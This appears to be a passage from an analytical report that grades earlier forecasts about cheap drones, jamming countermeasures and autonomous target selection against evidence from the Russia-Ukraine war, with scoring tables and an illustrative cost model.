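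Outsiders know even less about Russian output. Bendett thought Russia had probably used up to 4 million drones in 2024, compared with about 1.5 million for Ukraine. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russian production at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year.

Even by the lowest of these estimates, the forecasts of large numbers were right. Ukraine's 4.5 million drones in 2025 come to about 12,300 a day, slightly more than Hammes imagined a single factory making, though it took more than 500 companies to produce them. Some of the drones had printed parts, but most of the electronics came from China, and people assembled the drones by hand.

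### What a drone costs

Bondar puts the average price of an FPV drone at $200 to $1,000, and Matlack and colleagues found that press reports had converged on about $500. That figure usually leaves out labour, because many builders are volunteers. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry told Matlack and colleagues that Western countries could hardly match that price. Soldering one drone takes up to 45 minutes, which would add at most $30 at a wage of $40 an hour. Most of the extra cost in the West would therefore have to come from other work, such as design and testing, or from replacing the Chinese parts.

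OSW reports that Ukraine's government ordered 1.6 million drones in 2024 for 114 billion hryvnias, an average of about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,700) each. That average includes reconnaissance and long-range drones, so it's compatible with a price of $500 for an FPV drone, but it also shows that a drone force costs much more than the price of its cheapest drones would suggest. For 2025, the state budget set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones.

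The usual argument for cheap drones compares their price with that of other weapons. An army could buy 200 FPV drones at $500 each for the price of one Excalibur guided artillery shell, which cost about $100,000 when Hammes wrote in 2016. It could buy 6,000 for the price of one JASSM, an American air-launched missile that Hammes prices at $3 million in the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), and 8,000 for the price of a $4 million tank (an assumed round figure). At $1,000 per drone, these numbers halve. They also don't account for failures, and most FPV drones fail to destroy their targets.

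The comparison with the JASSM is not very informative. An ordinary FPV drone carries a small charge 5 to 15 kilometres, so even 6,000 of them couldn't destroy a bridge far behind the front. Excalibur is a fairer comparison, because Excalibur and FPV drones are both used against targets near the front. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes a $400 drone destroying a $19 million helicopter. The helicopter cost as much as 47,500 of the drones, but journalists report such cases because they are unusual.

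Hammes's forecast about the fuze was right on price and mostly wrong on range. FPV drones cost far less than $10,000, but most of them don't fly as far as an ordinary 155 mm shell, which travels more than 20 kilometres. Ukrainian manufacturers say their fibre-optic drones can reach 40 or 50 kilometres. Long-range attack drones fly much farther than any shell, but at the Shahed's price they cost more than the fuze.

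Weapons steered by people were the first to become very cheap. The general in 1975 and Hammes in 2016 both thought a cheap weapon should do without the expense of an operator. In Ukraine, using an operator turned out to be cheaper than using software to find and hit a moving target. A pilot needs goggles, a radio link and some training, and can launch another drone after crashing the last one. Software that does the same job needs a good camera, a powerful chip and a great deal of testing. In October 2025, OSW still thought that video from the drones' cameras was often too poor for accurate recognition. Bondar said that because AI took so many resources to develop, Ukrainian engineers had found a much simpler answer to jamming, the fibre-optic cable. By September 2026, Ukraine had approved 231 new types of fibre-optic drone that year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence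 Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026).

### What the sceptics got right

Gilli and Gilli were right that drones depend on an advanced industry, but Ukraine did not have to build all of it because China already had one and sold to anyone. According to OSW's customs data for 2024, China made 98% of the drones weighing up to 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported, nearly 600,000 of them, compared with 9.5% of those over 25 kilograms. About 90% of the optical fibre on the market was also Chinese, and Ukrainian factories bought Chinese motors, batteries and electronics.

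It is less clear whether China could cut off this supply. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine, but OSW found no sign of this in the customs data. Most of the goods arrive through third countries. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. Ukrainian firms have also begun to replace Chinese products, and Molloy mentions a local substitute for the Mavic called the "Shmavik".

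Some drones also still need satellite links. Ukraine's sea drones attack Russian ships 300 or 400 kilometres away, which Bondar credits to Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service. Ukraine got its link without the multibillion-dollar satellite programme that Gilli and Gilli had thought necessary, but it depends on a private American company. Pilots of most FPV drones instead use short-range radio, which Gilli and Gilli had described as "easy to jam" when Iraq used it for its Chinese drones.

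They were also right that drones need people and organisation behind them. Matlack and colleagues attribute Ukraine's results to a network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. The army formed its first drone assault companies in early 2023 and set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in June 2024. Gilli and Gilli had predicted resistance inside the military, and there was some. OSW reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, underestimated drones and blocked plans put forward by the new branch's first commander. But civilians from finance and software learned the work quickly, and about a dozen operators with enough drones could hold several kilometres of front, whereas a single Reaper needs hundreds of specialists.

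The barriers remained strongest for the more advanced drones. CNAS (2024) found that in early 2024 Russia still had a clear lead in purpose-built military drones, while Ukraine had fewer of them and could not see or strike as far behind the front. The larger drones also did badly against air defences, as Horowitz and colleagues had expected. Hammes recalled in 2024 that Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktars had come as a shock early in the war, until Russia organised its air defences and neutralised them. Horowitz and colleagues had expected the next big change to come from stealth, speed and swarming, but it came first from drones so cheap that their users could afford to lose most of them.

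### The scores

None of these forecasts has a usable date, so the table gives no timing verdicts.

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015: autonomous weapons will be ubiquitous and cheap to mass-produce | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | The quadcopters are cheap and numerous, but nearly all have pilots |
| Work and Brimley, 2014: low-cost drones using commercial technology will spread and bring back mass | Used routinely at scale | 1 | Both armies use them by the million |
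| Work and Brimley, 2014: increasingly autonomous systems will soon replace remotely piloted ones | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | Software took over parts of some flights, but piloted drones multiplied |
| Hammes, 2014: start-ups and other countries will make cheap, smart, deadly drones from commercial parts | Used in combat | 0.75 | Right about makers, parts and price, but most of the drones were not very smart |
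| Hammes, 2016: remote-control drones will appear before autonomous ones | Used in combat | 1 | FPV drones with human pilots came first |
| Hammes, 2016: autonomous drones will outrange artillery for much less than a $10,000 fuze | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | Right about price, mostly wrong about range and autonomy |
| Hammes, 2016: 3D printing will soon make swarms of autonomous drones affordable | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | Small groups can afford many drones, but mainly because of Chinese parts |
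| Gilli and Gilli, 2016: military drones are too difficult and expensive to make for them to spread easily | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | True of the most advanced drones only |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016: most countries will lack the crews, organisation and links to use drones well | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | Ukraine needed all three, but obtained them within a few years |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016: current-generation drones will have a minimal impact on wars between states | Changed the course of fighting | 0.75 | Air defences blunted the larger drones, but small ones that already existed mattered a great deal |

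The letter's score is the easiest to dispute. The letter was about weapons that choose their own targets, and crediting it for drones that it explicitly excluded would mean scoring a different forecast. But its signatories expected low prices because the weapons would need no scarce materials, and that reasoning held for the drones, so someone who cares mainly about price might give them 0.5 or even 0.75.

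Gilli and Gilli considered drones costing a few hundred dollars but mistakenly set them aside. They could fairly reply that they were writing about drones able to shift the balance of power, and that nobody in 2016 would have put a hobby quadcopter in that group. Horowitz and colleagues score higher because they limited their claim to the drones of the day and said what might change it. This makes their forecast more accurate, but less useful to an army deciding what to buy.

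Hammes's score of 1 is more impressive than Work and Brimley's. Drones were already getting cheaper in 2014, and simply extending that trend would have produced much the same forecast as Work and Brimley's. It was harder for Hammes to predict that remote control would come first, because most of his article argued that cheap autonomous drones were almost ready.

Hammes put a date on one forecast, writing in 2014 that "within the decade" American forces should expect attacks by cheap drones on every combat deployment. The war in Ukraine can't test that forecast, so it gets no score. In 2024 Hammes thought the general trend had held, but he was surprised by how quickly users had adapted. He gave the example of Ukrainian carpenters who lacked factories for advanced synthetic materials and instead built wooden attack drones with outboard motors and a range of 750 kilometres.

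## Jamming and the ways around it

Most of the cheap drones in Ukraine have a human pilot, and most of those pilots depend on a radio link. In the 2010s, several Pentagon studies treated such links as the main weakness of uncrewed weapons and as a reason to give them more autonomy, so that they could keep working if an enemy cut the link. Jamming in Ukraine turned out to be as serious as these studies predicted, but for about three years both armies mostly dealt with it by finding better links. When software did take over on large numbers of drones, it usually flew them only for the last stretch to the target.

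### The argument from cut links

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, made the argument early and clearly in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In one of its scenarios, American forces attacked a strong opponent's home territory and faced large numbers of drones. The Americans would want to jam the drones' control links, but "higher levels of on-board autonomy" would get around the jamming. The board also worried that American drones were vulnerable to jamming. The less autonomous ones depended on satellite or line-of-sight links, and nearly all the experience with them came from wars in which the enemy could not contest the air. An opponent might not need a jammer, because it could outbid the United States for the commercial satellite capacity that the drones used.

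Pentagon planners also saw dependence on communications as a reason for more autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* called for more autonomy partly to reduce reliance on "full-time high-speed communications links". The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) listed intermittent communications among six conditions that make autonomy more valuable. It also noted that a company can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people, but that relying on people this way might prove "challenging (or impossible)" in contested environments. In its roadmap for 2017 to 2042, the department expected soldiers eventually to work with "nearly fully autonomous" systems in contested areas.

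Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gave jamming as one of the main reasons an army might want autonomous weapons. But it also described CODE, a Pentagon research programme that was meant to keep a person in charge of a group of jammed drones over a link about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre treated what a drone should do after losing its link as a choice for governments, so the book has no forecast to score on this point.

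The argument that jamming will lead drones to act alone holds only if enemies attack radio links on a large scale, there is no cheaper way to keep the pilot connected, and the onboard software is good enough to replace the pilot. Even then, "acting alone" could mean navigating, finishing an attack or choosing a target, depending on when the drone loses its link. If the pilot has already marked a target, the software only has to keep it in view; otherwise, it would have to choose the target itself to carry out an attack.

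The official studies mostly stopped short of letting machines choose their own targets. The board wrote in 2012 that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level. Its 2016 study proposed a squadron of 10 to 40 drones that would keep working under jamming by passing messages along whatever local links were available, but would still need a connection to people whenever "lethal force is a factor". The 2017–2042 roadmap also left the decision to attack with the operator. These studies didn't predict that jamming would produce armies of machines that choose their own targets, so it would be unfair to mark them down because it did not.

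### What jamming did to the drones

A radio signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the jammer's signal reaches the drone about 100 times stronger than the pilot's. Armies tend to put jammers near what they most want to protect, so a pilot is especially likely to lose control at the end of an attack. Flying low makes this worse, because hills and buildings block the pilot's signal even when nobody is jamming it.

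An FPV drone's link carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. By then the command link had become remarkably resistant to Russian jamming, but video was still an acute weakness for both armies. The Russians mostly tried to blind the pilot by filling the screen with "snow", and used false signals much less.

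False signals can work very well for a while. Laichter and Moroziuk report that one Ukrainian unit discovered a command that told Russian drones to reconnect to their operators. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Jamming can also help without bringing drones down. After the same unit set up its equipment, Russian drones began to fly around the area, and a longer route leaves a drone with less range.

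The best-known loss figures come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank whose researchers have interviewed Ukrainian officers throughout the war. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues estimated that Ukraine had lost about 90% of the drones it used in the first months of the war. Quadcopters survived about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and found that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. Their *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

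Besides jamming, these figures reflect Russian fire, faulty parts and pilot error. The figures for 2022 and 2025 also measure different things, because an FPV drone is meant to destroy itself, while a reconnaissance quadcopter is meant to return. But drone pilots also considered jamming a major problem. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that he left "a bit disillusioned" and called ordinary FPV drones highly susceptible to jamming.

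Enemies did attack the links on a large scale, as the Pentagon studies had predicted. The studies were less accurate about which links would be hit hardest. The Defense Science Board's 2012 study gave a lot of attention to satellites, and The Washington Times (2017) reported a further warning from the board that jamming could, under severe stress, disable all commercial satellite communications and most military ones. In Ukraine, the commercial satellite service Starlink kept carrying a great deal of military traffic, while short-range radio came under constant attack. The board's *21st Century Military Operations in a Complex Electromagnetic Environment* was closer when it noted that electronics once limited to a few large countries were now available to "large and small actors" for electronic warfare.

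The 2012 study was also right about satellite navigation. It described cheap GPS jamming as a threat too well known to need discussion. Schwennesen found that by 2026 Ukrainian engineers assumed drones would lose satellite navigation near the front. Many short-range FPV drones were built without it, and their pilots found their way by knowing the landscape.

### New frequencies and relays

The quickest way round a jammer is to use a frequency it doesn't cover. Both armies have done this since early in the war, and some drones can now change channel in flight. Almost every radio-controlled drone benefits from switching frequencies, but "any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. It lasts only until the enemy notices the new frequency and builds a jammer for it.

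Switching from analogue to digital video also makes the picture clearer and harder to disrupt, but digital video costs more and arrives later. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone travels about 2.2 metres in the extra 80 milliseconds, which could be enough to miss a moving car. Analogue video was therefore still the usual choice for FPV drones at the front in early 2026, while digital video was spreading among drones on longer missions.

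A relay is a transmitter, often on a second drone, that passes signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. Because it can fly high and fairly close to the attacker, each signal travels a shorter distance and hills are less likely to block it. Ukrainian units were already using relays in the first half of the war, and Schwennesen expected both sides to use more of them. But a relay takes up another drone, and relaying the video lowers its quality. If the enemy finds the relay, a single hit can cut off every drone that depends on it.

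Some pilots have used commercial mobile phone networks to send commands to their drones and receive video. Schwennesen describes this method and connects it with Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine's security service attacked targets deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025. The operation reached about 4,000 kilometres, but the drones still had a connection to people. Anyone judging by the distance and the enemy's control of the airwaves would have expected the mission to need autonomous weapons.

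Neither army publishes figures for how many drones use relays or particular frequencies, but radio-controlled drones clearly remained the most common kind. Schwennesen expected analogue FPV drones to keep dominating at the front in the near to medium term because they respond quickly and cost little.

### Fibre-optic cable

Russian units were using fibre-optic drones by 2024, notably against Ukrainian supply roads in Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine followed. The cable defeats radio jamming and keeps the video clear when the drone flies low or behind a building. The drone is also much harder to detect because it sends out no radio signal.

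By January 2026 Schwennesen thought fibre-optic drones were "no longer niche", and described them as a substantial and growing share of the drones that deliver explosives. That share is hard to estimate more precisely from the number of approved models, because the army may buy thousands of one model and very few of another. The 231 fibre-optic types that Ukraine had approved by September 2026 made up about 36% of that year's new models.

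The cable has several drawbacks. It can snag on trees or break, and then the pilot loses the drone. The spool is heavy, so a drone of the same size carries less explosive, turns more slowly and costs more. The pilot has to plan a route that won't tangle the fibre, which makes it harder to circle back for another look. Most of the fibre comes from China.

None of this requires autonomy. A pilot controls a fibre-optic drone for the whole flight, just as with the first FPV drones. Commanders often chose fibre-optic drones where jamming was worst, which is where autonomy should have been most common if cut links were driving its adoption.

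### Terminal guidance

Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, terminal guidance software records the pattern in that part of the image, searches for it in each new camera frame, and steers the drone to keep the pattern in the right place as it grows. This is easier than recognising a target, because the software only has to match what the pilot marked and doesn't have to identify it as a truck.

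Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack, based on drone video that Russian forces had reportedly intercepted. The connection drops several times early in the flight, then a menu appears and the system waits for the pilot to confirm a target. About a minute into the footage, the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies the rest of the way without further input. The footage is better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration because the Russians had little reason to advertise a Ukrainian drone that could evade their jamming.

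Euromaidan Press also reports two limits. If the link fails before the pilot has confirmed a target, the attack may fail too. The system in the footage could not aim at a weak point on a vehicle, which matters a great deal against a tank. But a drone with this software can carry a heavier load than one with a spool of fibre, and it may be cheaper.

Ukrainian developers had tested such software earlier, but Axe dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones with ranges of up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) followed in 2026, and from that spring they repeatedly attacked Russian supply convoys. Jamming is a harder problem for these medium-range drones than for FPV drones, because they may lose contact long before they reach a target. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) explains that some use a downward-facing camera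 to compare the ground with stored images and work out their position without satellites or a pilot. American companies pioneered this method for missiles decades ago. If the connection returns near the target, a person can choose what to hit. Otherwise, the drone can attack a place that someone chose before launch, or its software has to choose a target.

Axe's claim that terminal guidance "largely solved" the jamming problem Jajcay described is probably too strong. Ukraine was still approving large numbers of fibre-optic drones in September 2026, more than a year after terminal guidance began to spread. Commanders would have little reason to put up with a heavy spool and a fragile cable if cheap software worked nearly everywhere. Neither army publishes how many of its drones have terminal guidance, so "on a large scale" could mean anything from a sizeable minority to most of them.

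### When cable is the better buy

A worked example shows why an army might want both. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose an army launches 100 FPV drones under lighter jamming. Thirty lose their link before the pilot has found a target, and another 20 lose it after the pilot has marked one. The other 50 keep their link, and 60% of those hit their targets. Without terminal guidance, the army gets 50 × 0.6 = 30 hits.

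If every drone had terminal guidance that worked 50% of the time, 10 of the 20 drones that lost their link late would hit their targets, for a total of 40 hits. The guidance would not help the 30 drones that lost their link early. In general, terminal guidance raises the hit rate by the share of drones that lose their link late, multiplied by the software's hit rate in those cases.

If 25 of every 100 fibre-optic drones break or tangle their cable and the other 75 hit 60% of the time, there are 45 hits. The assumed prices are $500 for a plain drone, $650 for one with terminal guidance and $1,000 for one with a cable. In a scenario with heavier jamming, 60 of every 100 radio drones lose their link early, 20 lose it late and 20 keep it.

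| | Lighter jamming | Heavier jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 plain radio drones | 30 | 12 |
| Hits per 100 with terminal guidance | 40 | 22 |
| Hits per 100 with cable | 45 | 45 |
| Cost per hit, plain radio | $1,667 | $4,167 |
| Cost per hit, terminal guidance | $1,625 | $2,955 |
| Cost per hit, cable | $2,222 | $2,222 |

Under lighter jamming, drones with terminal guidance cost slightly less per hit than plain drones, and cable drones cost the most. Under heavier jamming, cable drones cost the least. If late losses stay at 20%, cable becomes cheaper per hit once about 48% of the radio drones lose their link early.

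That calculation assumes money is the main constraint. If the army has plenty of drones but too few trained pilots, hits per flight matter more, and cable does better once early losses pass about 22%. An army might reasonably stay with plain drones if only 10 in 100 lose their link late and 30 lose it early, because terminal guidance would then raise the number of hits from 36 to 41 but also raise the cost per hit from $1,389 to $1,585.

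The example leaves out range, the weight of the explosive and the value of the target, but it shows why stronger jamming doesn't always favour more software. Terminal guidance is worth buying when jamming starts close to the target. Jamming that starts much earlier favours cable, if the target is within the cable's reach.

### Whether anyone foresaw the cable

None of the forecasts discussed here mentions aerial drones controlled through a cable. This is surprising, because armies had been steering anti-tank missiles through wires since the 1950s, and some versions of the Israeli Spike missile use optical fibre.

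The Defense Science Board's 2016 study came close to the idea of using a wire to get around jamming when it discussed Seafox, a small underwater vehicle that an operator steers through a wire to destroy sea mines. The study recommended giving Seafox more autonomy and a new way to communicate, so that people would no longer have to enter the minefield to steer it. This made sense for clearing mines, but it treated the wire as a limitation of an older system. Nobody seems to have considered whether a wire might help with the jamming that the study raised as a concern elsewhere.

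Forecasters may have missed the cable partly because they hadn't expected small, disposable, piloted drones to matter so much. The Pentagon may have been thinking of drones like the Reaper, which flies for many hours and can be thousands of kilometres from its pilot, so a cable would be unworkable. A cable makes much more sense for a drone that flies 10 kilometres and never returns.

In 2012 the board warned against "mirroring", or assuming that the best answer to an advanced autonomous drone is a more advanced drone of one's own. The same caution could apply to jamming, where the most effective answer to advanced electronics was sometimes to control the drone through a glass-fibre cable.

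### Was the software ready?

In its 2012 study, the board judged that machine perception was not yet good enough for an operator to delegate to it confidently, and called for much more research on it. The board considered simpler functions, such as flying between set points and returning to base after losing contact, ready but underused.

By 2016 the board rated object recognition as "available today" and said that an understanding of whole scenes might be available in the long term. Terminal guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones nine years later, although it is less demanding than object recognition. The cost of good enough cameras and chips for small drones probably caused part of the delay. The 2017–2042 roadmap identified part of this problem when it noted that many AI systems did their computing in remote data centres, which a jammed drone can't reach. It predicted that software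 compact enough to run on board would arrive in the "mid-term".

### The scores

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012: less autonomous drones are extremely vulnerable through their links | Used routinely at scale | 0.75 | None | Jamming became routine and stopped many drones, but piloted ones adapted and stayed dominant |
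| Defense Science Board, 2012: onboard autonomy would get round the jamming of control links | Used in combat | 1 | None | Terminal guidance has done this in combat |
| Defense Science Board, 2016: ground forces will need a high degree of autonomy in their weapons | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Software flies the end of many attacks, but pilots do most of the work |
| Department of Defense, 2017–2042 roadmap: AI will become compact enough to run on uncrewed vehicles | Demonstrated | 1 | None | Small drones now carry tracking software |
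| Department of Defense, 2017–2042 roadmap: soldiers will work with nearly fully autonomous systems in contested areas | Used routinely at scale | None yet | Not yet due | Expected in the "far-term" of a plan that runs to 2042 |
| The general argument: cut links will force weapons to act alone | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | None | Jamming did push armies towards onboard guidance, but cheaper remedies came first and kept people in control |

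The board's 2016 statement that autonomy is more valuable when communications are intermittent gets no score, because almost any outcome would have fit it. The 2011 roadmap also gets no score, because it set a goal rather than made a forecast.

The two forecasts that scored 1 were fairly easy to make. By 2012 missiles had been homing in on targets without a radio link for decades, and the forecasts said only that a drone could do the same. The prediction that armies would need a high degree of autonomy was riskier, and so far it has mostly been wrong.

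None of the forecasters gave a usable date for armies adopting autonomy, so their forecasts can't be scored as too early under the rule, even though jamming was heavy from 2022 and terminal guidance didn't spread until 2025. The closest thing to a timing mistake is the 2016 rating of object recognition as already available. The technology did exist by then, but it was too expensive for armies to use on drones they would lose by the thousand.

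The general argument's score of 0.5 depends on what "act alone" means. If a drone only has to finish an attack without its pilot, 0.75 could be reasonable. If it has to choose its own target, the score would be 0.25 or less, because a person still chooses the target when a drone uses terminal guidance.

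## How far machines came to choose targets

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. The two best-known forecasts about autonomous weapons concerned machines that would choose targets themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, reported that "some military and robotics experts" thought fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. The 2015 open letter called their deployment feasible "within years, not decades".

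So far the letter's forecast looks more accurate than the Human Rights Watch report's. In July 2026, eleven years after the letter and less than fourteen after the report, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its software had apparently picked the final target. But most earlier reports of machines choosing targets rest on thin evidence, and by some definitions weapons that choose their own targets existed long before either forecast.

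### What would count

Both are forecasts that something would become possible, so under the scoring rule a single working system is enough to make them true. Deciding which systems qualify is harder.

The Pentagon's definition is broad. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey found 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and shells. Four were loitering munitions, all Israeli: the radar-hunting Harpy, its successors the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. Scharre's 2018 briefing slides, *Autonomous Weapons*, also listed the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, both forecasts predicted something that armies had already bought.

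Human Rights Watch avoided this problem by calling missile-defence guns "automatic". It took the term from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguished automatic machines, which carry out a set sequence in a structured setting, from autonomous ones, which cope with open and unstructured surroundings. "Automatic" reasonably describes a gun on a ship, but it fits the Harpy less well. Human Rights Watch called the Harpy a precursor, saying that humans still controlled the decision to use force, but people decide only where it searches and what kind of target it looks for, and nobody approves its attack.

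Still, few readers in 2012 or 2015 would have pictured a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the letter's example was an armed quadcopter. The scores below therefore use a narrower reading, in which the weapon must find its target among ordinary vehicles, buildings or people and attack it without anyone's approval.

### The doubts of 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen explained why this narrower kind of weapon was hard to build. Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s, and the versions in service in 2017 still worked in much the same way. The software compared sensor data with a library of stored patterns. It typically recognised tanks by their shape and height and submarines by their sound. Only sentry guns looked for people, and they couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian. One South Korean model, by then retired, could recognise raised arms as surrender.

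They gave two reasons for the slow progress. Developers needed pictures of each target in many kinds of weather and against many backgrounds, but armies had few such pictures and often classified them. Machine learning was expected to improve recognition, but nobody could be sure how a trained system would react to something unlike its training examples, so armies had kept such systems in the laboratory.

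There were also obstacles besides software. The United States, Britain and Germany each started work on loitering munitions that would attack unaided, but all three gave up, partly because of cost and technical trouble and partly because of controversy over letting machines choose targets. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Armies that had such weapons didn't always let them attack unaided. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in charge when it attacked Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016.

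*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, raised similar doubts, based on a theory of how people and machines reason. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, which a computer can learn through constant feedback. Following a route means applying rules. When no rule quite fits, a pilot needs knowledge and, in the most uncertain cases, expert judgement, and computers were poor at both.

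On this account, a drone should be able to fly itself long before it can choose whom to attack. The sky contains few obstacles, and a missile can hit a fixed building from its coordinates. A drone hunting one person must determine from live images that it has found the right person and that the attack will kill nobody else. Cummings cited an image-recognition program that named objects correctly only 15.8% of the time when choosing among 22,000 categories. Other programs reached 60–70% with 1,000 categories. She wrote that identifying a particular truck with particular people in it was "multiple orders of magnitude more difficult" than telling a car from a bicycle at close range. She concluded that letting a machine decide whether a specific target met the criteria for an attack was "still several years away".

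### Libya and the Lancet

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops in 2020 with armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that crashes into its target. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers took this to be the first attack by a killer robot.

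A drone can attack without a link to its operator and still hit a target that a person has chosen. According to *Slippery Slope* (2021), a study of the arms industry by the Dutch peace group PAX, the Kargu's manufacturer was adding AI, including facial recognition. But the company also said that the drone could attack on its own "through the entry of target coordinates", which means a person has picked the spot. The panel did not describe any particular attack in which software had chosen the target. The Kargu-2 was used in combat, but there is no good evidence that it selected its own targets.

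The next candidate was the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. In autumn 2023, videos from its operators' screens began to show the words "target locked" and a box that could follow the target as it moved. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reports that on 14 February 2024 the journalist David Hambling pointed out that the box and the message had disappeared from about two weeks' worth of new videos. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it.

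Nobody outside Russia could check Hambling's analysis, and Russia might have hidden the display. But Alexander Kott, whose study of older forecasts supplied part of the scoring rule used here, thought the analysis looked "about right", though he added that independent confirmation probably could not exist. Footage from late January 2024 also fits the analysis. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes one video in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

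Even when the display worked, it did not show that the Lancet was choosing targets, because the box could have been highlighting a vehicle for the operator or following one the operator had already picked. The manufacturer advertised autonomous identification and attack, and reports made the same claim about the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone from that period, but Breaking Defense found no analyst who could verify either claim. The Lancet got as far as using some kind of recognition software in combat, but apparently stopped using it later.

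### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had once sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", to find and attack targets by themselves. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones had no connection to anyone, so there was no video. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) called the interview the most compelling evidence so far that machines had killed people autonomously.

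If the account is true, software chose the targets, and the weapon was almost exactly the one the open letter had described. It would also meet the second threshold, use in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and qualifies the account with "if confirmed".

There are reasons to be cautious about Kokhanovskyy's account. He supplies drone technology and was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so he was partly advertising. The pilots who flew over afterwards could see that the soldiers were dead but perhaps not what had killed them, since both sides were firing many kinds of weapons in the area. On the other hand, Ukraine bars its drones from attacking people without human control in the final stage, and he may be embarrassing his own side by admitting to a test that seems to conflict with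 this rule. Officials at the same event said that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rule, which makes the admission less awkward.

The test probably happened, but one supplier's account doesn't meet the scoring rule's standard of evidence. It was also a one-off, which one academic who spoke to *New Scientist* took as a sign that the army had found drones more effective with people involved.

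### What the studies of 2025 found

In 2025 two Washington think tanks studied the whole front rather than single incidents. One of them, CSIS, found that software could do several parts of an attack, such as recognising a vehicle or flying the last stretch, but seldom the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that people still made the decisions to attack. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year, so about one in 200 had such software. Most of those 10,000 would not have been autonomous weapons.

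In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War likewise found that neither army was using AI drones at scale, but it described two systems that might already have been choosing targets. A Ukrainian start-up said in May that its "mother drone", which carries two FPV drones, had flown its first autonomous missions. Days later Ukraine's digital minister said that a drone of this kind could find and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away. Both the company and the minister had an interest in promoting the drones, and neither explained whether a person had picked the targets beforehand.

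The other system was a Russian drone. A Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare said it had a range of up to 80 kilometres, navigated by comparing the ground with stored images, and detected, classified and selected its own target without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. The drones could work alone but often flew in small groups, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. The description matches the V2U. Its camera, laser rangefinder and Nvidia computer module would suit a weapon that selects targets, and the detailed list of parts suggests that Ukrainians had taken one apart.

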